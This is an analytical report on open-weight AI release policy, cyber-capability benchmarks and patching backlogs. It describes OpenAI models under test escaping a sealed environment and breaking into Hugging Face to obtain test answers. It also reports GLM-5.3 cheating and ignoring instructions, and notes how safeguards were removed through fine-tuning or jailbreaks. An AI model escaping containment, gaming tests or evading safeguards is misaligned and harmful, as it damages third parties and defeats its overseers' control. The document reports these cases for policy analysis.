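The result would reverse if defenders found substitutes quickly, at a rate of 1.5, and sophisticated attackers found them slowly, at 0.2. Release would then add 0.22 to defenders after a year and 0.82 to those attackers. The result also depends on how useful the model is to each group. Commey's baseline makes it slightly more useful to sophisticated attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, release adds more to sophisticated attackers for the first seven months and more to defenders after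 that.

Opportunistic attackers gain the most, because they have no other way to get the model. Commey multiplies each group's gain by the harm or protection that a unit of capability produces, then adds a penalty because released weights can't be recalled. If a unit counts equally for defenders, sophisticated attackers and opportunistic attackers, the protection one year after release is 0.50 and the harm is 1.39. Even without the penalty, the two would be equal only if opportunistic attackers did about 11% as much harm with a unit of capability as sophisticated attackers do.

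Whether attackers gain most from a model's release depends on the attack. If an attack still takes expertise, money and patience with an AI's help, it may stay out of their reach, and release could do more good than harm. Fraud takes less of all three, and many more people are willing to try it.

### Whether a head start protects anyone

A defender-first window works, in Commey's sense, if the chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. The chance of that is

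*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*) × *T*)),

where *m* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *s* is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and *T* is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second part is the chance that one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders need about five months on average (*m* = 2.5) and attackers about a year (*s* = 0.95). A one-year window then works about 70% of the time, compared with 42% for a three-month window and 72% for an endless one. If defenders need two years on average (*m* = 0.5) and attackers three months (*s* = 4), a one-year window works only 11% of the time, and making it endless adds almost nothing. Making the defenders five times faster would raise the chance to 38%.

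Knowing how long a window lasts therefore gives outsiders little idea of how much protection it provides. Commey would tie windows to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. His formula follows a single representative deployment, so even a 70% chance gives no information about organisations that the developer left out. It also omits leaks from the chosen recipients.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable view of windows. Their model is a game in which an AI company decides when to release, and then an attacker and a defender race over the same software flaws. Each side can attempt one step a week. The attacker has to either find a flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install.

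The defender has more steps to complete than the attacker, so giving both sides the same better model may not help the defender. With the success rates that Landolt and colleagues assign to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to get a working exploit, and a defender needs about ten weeks to ship a patch. If only the defender has Mythos and the attacker uses its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs nearly twelve weeks, so the defender ships first.

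They ran the game for five models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. When both sides had the same model, better models made attacks more frequent, from 0.27 to 0.34 on their scale, while the defender's losses hardly changed. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in place. When the defender had Mythos and the attacker was one model behind, losses fell by more than a quarter. A defender-first window was the company's best choice in 80% to 95% of random draws from the estimated success rates for each of the four moves from one model to the next. The best window for Mythos was about 168 days if the two sides were racing over two flaws, and half that for one.

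These results depend on the strong assumption that the attacker can't get the new model until the company releases it, whereas Commey lets attackers find substitutes. Putting a 168-day window into his formula gives a 58% chance of success at his baseline rates, and 37% if attackers need only three months on average to find a substitute. Landolt and colleagues also represent all defenders as one, so nobody is left out of the early release. Their success rates are estimates that five copies of GPT-5.1, playing different security experts, made from benchmark results, so the 80% to 95% measures only how robust the answer is to disagreement among those five. Landolt and colleagues warn that the calendar length of the window is approximate.

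Developers already give defenders early access to new models. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can therefore still give defenders a head start.

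### Four policies under 2,048 assumptions

Commey compares four ways of releasing a model:

- controlled access, through a hosted service or to approved users;
- a defender-first window, followed by public release with safeguards;
- immediate release of safeguarded open weights;
- immediate release of minimally restricted open weights.

He scores each policy by adding up its benefits over time, then subtracting the harm and any one-off loss that can't be undone. Safeguards on open weights have some value even though sophisticated attackers can remove them. At baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders.

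With the baseline numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Controlled access scores well below both, and minimally restricted weights score worst. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

He then varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. All the inputs are illustrative, and these percentages are shares of the assumptions he tried, not probabilities that a policy is right. The results also depend heavily on the ranges he chose. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of cases when he narrowed the ranges, but in 32.3% when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

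Controlled access won 2.5% of the cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. The share won by safeguarded open weights rose from 26.8% to 60.4% as Commey increased the extra protection that comes from having many independent defenders. LeCun relies on this mechanism when he says that the good guys are more numerous.

Two of Commey's choices favour openness. He lets attackers find substitutes at 0.3 to 3 times the speed of defenders, so attackers are faster in roughly three-quarters of the combinations. He also gives open release larger benefits from things like privacy, competition and local control in every combination. Controlled access came out best in 31.5% of the cases where those benefits were smallest and 6.5% where they were largest, so part of the support for open weights comes from advantages unrelated to stopping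 attacks. Commey calls the ordering of these benefits his most consequential structural assumption.

Commey's baseline also favours control by assuming that hosted models are subject to only 4% as much opportunistic misuse as minimally restricted open weights. If jailbreaks or stolen accounts allow more misuse than that, control loses some of its advantage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20.

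### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a real release decision would need and that nobody has yet measured:

1. how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
2. how long different kinds of defenders take to get one that they may legally use, and at what cost;
3. how long defenders take to get from having a model to having tested protection in place;
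4. how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
5. how much extra protection comes from wider participation, and whether a unit of capability goes further in attack or in defence;
6. how often a hosted model's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long defenders wait for an exception, and whether they can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

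Benchmarks don't show who gains most when a model is released. The UK AI Security Institute has measured how far open models trail closed ones on hacking tasks, but an attacker may get hold of a closed model before open models catch up, or need extra time to make an open one work. Hosted models can also refuse to help defenders. Hugging Face found in July 2026 that they refused to analyse the evidence of a break-in on its systems, though one case doesn't show how common the problem is.

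Commey suggests that developers collect this evidence as they go by recording who received a model early, when those recipients had protection running, and when a substitute appeared. Without these records, he writes, nobody can tell a defender's head start from "privileged access that never became protection".

### "They will get it anyway"

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models can backfire if governments don't offer supervised alternatives, because people will turn to informal channels and foreign providers, where nobody is watching. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite American export controls, and to a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned public AI tools. He adds that only 39 countries host public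 cloud regions, and 30 of those have regions with GPUs. Defenders elsewhere have fewer ways to get a substitute, which supports Commey's assumption that defenders wait longer.

The rest of Gomes's evidence covers only some attackers. Smugglers who can move $160 million of chips are clearly sophisticated, and employees who open a banned chatbot show that people ignore restrictions when a convenient substitute exists. Neither example shows that a low-skilled attacker could find a substitute for a model stronger than any publicly available one. Gomes also wants to move the controls into the chips that run the models, not to release models without supervision.

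Sometimes another developer publishes comparable weights, which gives everyone a convenient substitute at once. Commey's equations leave this out because they assume that each group finds substitutes independently. If such a release arrives after six months on average, the chance that it hasn't come within a year is about 14%. Every figure in the table's one-year column is then multiplied by that chance, falling to 0.05 for sophisticated attackers, 0.07 for defenders and 0.14 for opportunistic attackers. Withholding matters much less for everyone, but opportunistic attackers still gain the most from release.

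Tse and colleagues point out that a sophisticated team can strip the safeguards from an open model and publish the result, which opportunistic attackers can then download and run. One such team could undo much of the 62% deterrence that Commey credits to safeguards. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the risk from the largest open models, because those models need so much computing power, but smaller models have no such barrier.

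Commey also considers the case that best supports the argument that attackers will get the model anyway, in which the attacker is a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the model then denies that state nothing and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. But release is still worthwhile only if the yearly gain in defence and other benefits exceeds the added opportunistic misuse plus a yearly amount for the loss that can't be undone. The argument is true of only some attackers and removes only their gain from the harms of release, so it does not justify release by itself. It can also remove some of the benefits, because a bank that already has a comparable hosted model gains little from the release.

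## How quickly open models catch up, and how defenders have used them

When a developer withholds a model, people without access have to wait for a substitute, at most until someone else publishes weights that are about as good. In 2026, several testers measured how long open models take to catch up in hacking ability. That July, one group of defenders responded to a break-in at Hugging Face using a model that had partly caught up.

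### Four to seven months

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its first comparison of open-weight and hosted models on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. In AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and breaking into websites. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest eight would normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex,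 which were both four months older.

The second test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker with a foothold in the network must complete 32 steps, most of which depend on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track during a long task.

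At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek was a weaker attacker. It got less far on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been a leading hacking model. But on short tasks that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 could both solve every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At these prices, an attacker does not need LeCun's 2,000 hidden GPUs.

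The range had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so every model looked stronger on it than it would in a well-run company. This applies to both open-weight and hosted models, so we can infer little from it about the gap between them. AISI also made no special effort to tune the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker with the weights could spend weeks tuning them.

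The American counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached the same figure for GLM-5.2 with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability is close to that of Opus 4.6, which puts it four months behind, and that its general ability is about six months behind. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. But GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private so that no developer could train on the answers.

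### The gap on the hardest tasks

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and published the weights afterwards. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before the weights were published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

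The widest gap was on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, a model has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The most powerful kind lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest American models built this kind for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 built none.

It did finish the whole range once in ten attempts, while the best hosted models finished six or seven times in ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, seven attempts would give an attacker roughly even odds of finishing at least once, though on a real network the failed attempts might alert somebody. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model of any kind to finish the range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*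 (2026). A model bound for open release did the same about three months later, but much less reliably.

The measured lag is therefore shorter if testers look for an open-weight model's first success at a task than if they require it to succeed reliably.

In July, AISI warned that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can. They have an interest in the comparison because they work at Anthropic, which sells competing models and had restricted Mythos Preview because of this ability. They also report that in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of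 the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They cite CAISI, which in September judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many hacking tests into one index, found a longer lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best hosted models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the same figure on 23 October for the gap between "today's best open-weight model" and the hosted models it matches. That gap reaches back to roughly April and Mythos Preview if counted from October, but to the start of the year, before the jump, if counted from GLM-5.3's release in August.

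| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable hosted model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| Kimi K3 | first full run of The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | about 3, but one run in ten |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, combined index | best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 |

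Epoch's figure is a reason to doubt that the narrowing AISI saw will continue, though it doesn't prove that the gap has widened since July, because the two groups use different tests. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, so open-weight models may be further behind on hacking than on everything else. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2.

All the open-weight models in the table come from three Chinese companies. If those companies stopped publishing weights, or their government stopped them, the lag could grow very quickly.

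### What open models may match next

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) gives an idea of what open models could do in 2027 if they lag by this much. It describes AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts reviewed the network's security design, and unlike The Last Ones, it had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

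The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

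Several things made the task easier than an attack on a real company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Each machine had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching the network or responding to the attack. One of Windows's stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in setting up the network let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Zero Energy also left out the cloud services, users and old equipment found in real networks, though old equipment usually helps the intruder.

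If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one with similar abilities would arrive in roughly the first half of 2027, though this estimate is based on only a handful of models. In July, Kimi K3 completed none of the hardest exploits, which suggests that the last part of the gap could take longer to close, but GLM-5.3's progress a month later suggests that it might not.

### Who used the time

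A lag of about half a year is much shorter than the waits of a year or more in Commey's illustrative model. It supports the argument that withholding a model only delays open access to similar capabilities. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time.

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. That figure comes from Anthropic, and the flaws have not necessarily been fixed. Nobody knows how many of these vulnerabilities attackers would have found with GLM-5.3.

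Defenders outside the programme had to wait like everyone else. They could pay for hosted models, but safeguards restricted their use for security work. Attackers had other options. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI. It attributed the rise to the spread of free hacking frameworks, which attackers were combining with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The NCSC did not say how much of the rise came from each source, so its explanation is evidence both that open-weight models help attackers and that keeping the weights private does not shut attackers out.

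The timing also suggests that GLM-5.3 may have contributed to the rise in attacks. In late September, about a month after its release, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. By November, attacks had risen. However, the frameworks may explain the rise as well as the model does, and the NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. It described the tools as fast, persistent and cheap, but also noisy and therefore easy to detect, and said that basic security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

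This looks like the behaviour of opportunistic attackers. But the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most popular framework, so sophisticated attackers evidently use cheap tools too.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that ideas for autonomous defence were not mature enough to rely on. Tests of GLM-5.3 give some reason to agree with him. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model succeeded at some multistage attacks and broke its instructions in separate evaluations. A defender who gives the model administrator passwords has to worry about it occasionally ignoring instructions, while an attacker may not mind.

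### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most of the world's open-weight models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its internal systems. The agent got in through the system that processes datasets, collected credentials and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with the public models.

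Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes two uses of AI in the defence. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort real signals from routine noise, flagged the break-in. The responders then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. They first tried hosted models from leading developers, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code in bulk. The providers' safeguards could not tell a responder from an attacker and blocked the requests.

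The responders switched to GLM-5.2, running on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours, work they would have expected to take days. None of the attack data, including the passwords in it, left the company.

At that point nobody at Hugging Face knew who was behind the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the filters used in its public service. The test environment was supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but the models found a previously unknown flaw that let them out. They inferred that Hugging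 Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

OpenAI said that its own security team had noticed the unusual activity, and that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun its analysis by the time the two companies made contact. OpenAI later said it had never meant to release the prototype and had deactivated and encrypted it.

### What the defenders' success shows

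The episode only loosely fits LeCun's slogan, because he expected smarter, good AIs to take down the bad ones, and here the defenders had the weaker model. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of The Last Ones, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. It was still useful, because reading 17,000 log entries takes persistence and speed more than hacking skill. For this kind of work, defenders may not need a model as strong as the attacker's, and they benefit from an open-weight one even when it is months behind.

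The same fact weakens the case for releasing the strongest models. If GLM-5.2 was good enough, an older open-weight model might have been too, though nobody reran the analysis with one. A rule that delayed the release of only the most capable weights by a year might have made no difference to Hugging Face.

Some accounts credited the open model with more than Hugging Face did. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. Hugging Face did not name the model behind its alarm system, and by its own account it used GLM-5.2 only after the agent had spread and taken credentials. Quick analysis matters because it helps responders remove an intruder and replace the right passwords, but it is still far from LeCun's picture of AI stopping AI. Among other improvements, Hugging Face later made sure that a serious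 alert reaches a human within minutes on any day of the week, which would have helped whichever model the company used, even if it used none.

Hugging Face itself estimated that the work took hours instead of days, and no controlled comparison exists to check that estimate. The company earns its money from open models. But it also had some incentive to play the episode down, since a break-in is embarrassing, and OpenAI independently confirmed that the responders were already using open models when the two teams first spoke.

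### The dispute over its lesson

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that a company under attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag its account. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. He argued that attackers ignore guardrails, that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that open release is the fastest way to give those capabilities to everyone, not only the biggest companies. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, concluded that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

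The programmer Simon Willison was angrier that an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face while the hosted models on sale could not help the company respond. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls this the strongest case yet that uneven access to models is hurting software security, and thinks the restrictions on hosted models may be making people less safe. He adds that Claude Fable 5 would not even proofread his article about the attack.

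Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models, which some people in Washington favour, would have deprived Hugging Face, an American company, of the tool it defended itself with. This is a good argument against suddenly banning models that people already rely on. It is a weaker argument for open release in general, because Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself, and an American open-weight model might have been enough.

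Delangue had said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated and said the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Hugging Face was much better equipped to defend itself than a hospital. It had engineers who knew how to run a large language model, machines to run it on, and a reason to have tried GLM-5.2 before. CAISI used rented data-centre GPUs to test the same model.

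Kimi K3 would be even harder to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, so its weights alone would take 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Its licence lets companies use it internally, so the obstacles are hardware and staff.

Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than its supporters did. It wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was passing its experience on to the providers. It advised others to choose and check a capable model that they can run themselves before an attack comes. The attacker's lack of safeguards is also a poor guide to ordinary attackers, because OpenAI had switched the safeguards off on purpose, without any role for open weights or a jailbreak.

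### Access programmes for vetted defenders

Developers of hosted models have also responded to the problem by checking who the defenders are and relaxing the safeguards for them. Project Glasswing did this for Mythos Preview. Security teams can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to it after the intrusion.

The scheme already existed in July, which weakens the claim that only open weights could have helped. But Hugging Face joined only afterwards, and this counts against the scheme. If one of the best-known companies in AI had no suitable access when it needed it, thousands of less prominent firms probably have none either. Hugging Face did not mention trying to get access earlier, so the problem may have been its preparation more than the scheme. It advises having a model ready in advance, which takes the same foresight as applying to the scheme.

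Even with a perfect programme, open weights would keep some advantages. A responder who uses a hosted model has to send a record of the break-in, possibly including live passwords, to another company. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's service, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose models had attacked it. Defenders can also lose access to hosted models. Forlini reports that in June the American government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak. A company that had built its defences around either model could have lost those defences, whereas nobody can withdraw weights that a defender has already downloaded.

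Meanwhile, the safeguards on hosted models are getting stricter. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the forbidden requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that accounts it considers higher risk face broader refusals. The tests cover attempts at misuse, so they don't measure how many honest responders the model turns away. But a responder's account that suddenly submits thousands of malicious commands looks much like a higher-risk one, and a responder who hasn't registered beforehand is likely to be refused in the middle of an incident.

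Withholding a model's weights need not delay vetted defenders much. Other defenders have to wait about half a year for an open-weight equivalent or use an older open model. A hospital with no security staff may get little from either vetted access or open weights, since somebody has to apply to the programme or set up the model, and then act on what it finds.

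## Cyberattacks: from a found flaw to an installed fix

The defensive case for open release assumes that access to a model leads to working protection. That assumption should be easiest to meet in cybersecurity, where a patch can remove a flaw completely and reach millions of computers overnight.

Finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Somebody has to confirm that it is real and that an attacker could use it. The finder then reports it to the people who maintain the software, who write and release a patch. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the patch, and anyone who doesn't is still exposed. AI has made finding flaws far faster and cheaper, but it has helped much less with the later steps, and least with installation.

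### Finding flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of code, based on real software, for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%), up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, and patched 43 (68%). The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and offered patches for 11.

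An algorithm scored the patches, so they didn't have to be accepted by maintainers or installed by users. The finalists later worked with real maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that the finalists had found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects, including Android and Linux.

DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source, but the teams could publish their tools without anyone publishing the weights of the models behind them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in credits to use the company's models in the final. Open-sourcing the systems therefore doesn't by itself support the case for open-weight models.

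Language models have since become much better at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Searches are also cheap. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) examines a campaign in which Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview a thousand times on the OpenBSD operating system and found "several dozen" flaws for under $20,000. If that means 24 to 48 flaws, each cost at most $417 to $833 to find, not counting any work done outside Anthropic.

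The number of known flaws has risen accordingly. In mid-November 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported, citing the security firm VulnCheck, that the year's recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than it had fixed in any earlier full year.

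Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That share has held steady while the total has more than doubled to 100,000, so if the share is right, the number of exploited flaws has at least doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. The damage may not have doubled, since an attacker with two ways into a company may use only one. But defenders have about twice as many exploited flaws to fix, and they have to pick them out of a list about twice as long.

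### Confirming and fixing them

Pesoli and colleagues argue that the scarce resource in security is now "defender remediation throughput", meaning the rate at which defenders can check, fix and ship. Their model of a search campaign gives the cost of each accepted fix as

(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *p*),

where *G* is the cost of running the AI to produce reports, *V* is the cost of checking them, *R* is the cost of preparing patches and tests, and *T* is the cost of the maintainers' own work in reviewing and releasing the fix. *N* is the number of reports, and *p* is the share that turn out to be real vulnerabilities. A cheaper model lowers *G*. It lowers the other costs only if it also produces better evidence, and it can raise them if it produces more false alarms.

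Pesoli and colleagues estimated the cost per vulnerability of a two-week search of the Firefox browser's code by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and 22 were real vulnerabilities, so Mozilla had to read about five reports for each real one. Nobody has published how long the checking took, so they assumed half an hour to two hours per report at $100 to $250 an hour, which comes to between $255 and $2,545 per vulnerability. If running the model cost $5,000 to $20,000, that would add $227 to $909 per vulnerability.

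If the model cost $10,000 and the checking cost $20,000, each vulnerability would cost about $1,364 to find and confirm. A free model would lower that only to $909, and somebody would still have to write the patch.

Better models do reduce the checking, and Mozilla shows how well the whole process can go. Using Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in a single release, Firefox 150. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. But Mozilla connected the model to systems it already had for testing code, removing duplicate reports, tracking bugs and releasing fixes. It also employs people to do this work, and Firefox normally updates itself.

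Volunteers are in a different position. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a data-transfer tool used by billions of devices, has written about the project's experience with AI reports. Happe and colleagues report that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025, while the number of reports reached a record. Early in 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for them. The reports then improved, but they took up even more of the maintainers' time than the bad ones had. The maintainers found themselves "spending multiple hours a day looking at good bug reports".

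Maintainers could also let AI check and accept the patches, and curl's maintainers do use AI tools. But an attacker can disguise a new flaw as a helpful fix. Happe and colleagues cite research in which automated defences caught only about 62% of such attempts and attacking cost about a thousand times less than defending. Until that changes, a project that takes patches from strangers has good reason to keep a person in charge of accepting them.

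### Project Glasswing's backlog

Project Glasswing, the early-access programme for Mythos Preview, is a real test of giving defenders access to a model first. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software.

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that most partners had each found hundreds of severe flaws. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them severe. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of these the partners have fixed, because companies often repair their own products quietly.

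Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table gives its published May count of flaws that the model rated high or critical. The number that reached maintainers includes some that Anthropic sent unchecked at the maintainers' request.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
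| Turned out to be high or critical | 1,094 |
| Had reached maintainers | 530 |
| Had a patch | 75 |

According to the public ledger, as quoted by Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them.

Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and most of that time remained. Anthropic had probably also missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But it conceded that the low number reflected a real problem, since Anthropic was adding work to an overloaded system. Severe flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

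By November, the 90 days had long passed for the flaws in the table. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that, by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity's count, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that maintainers had received. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total had reached 37,966 findings. Nearly 12,000 of them had arrived since September, while the ledger gained just 15 fixes.

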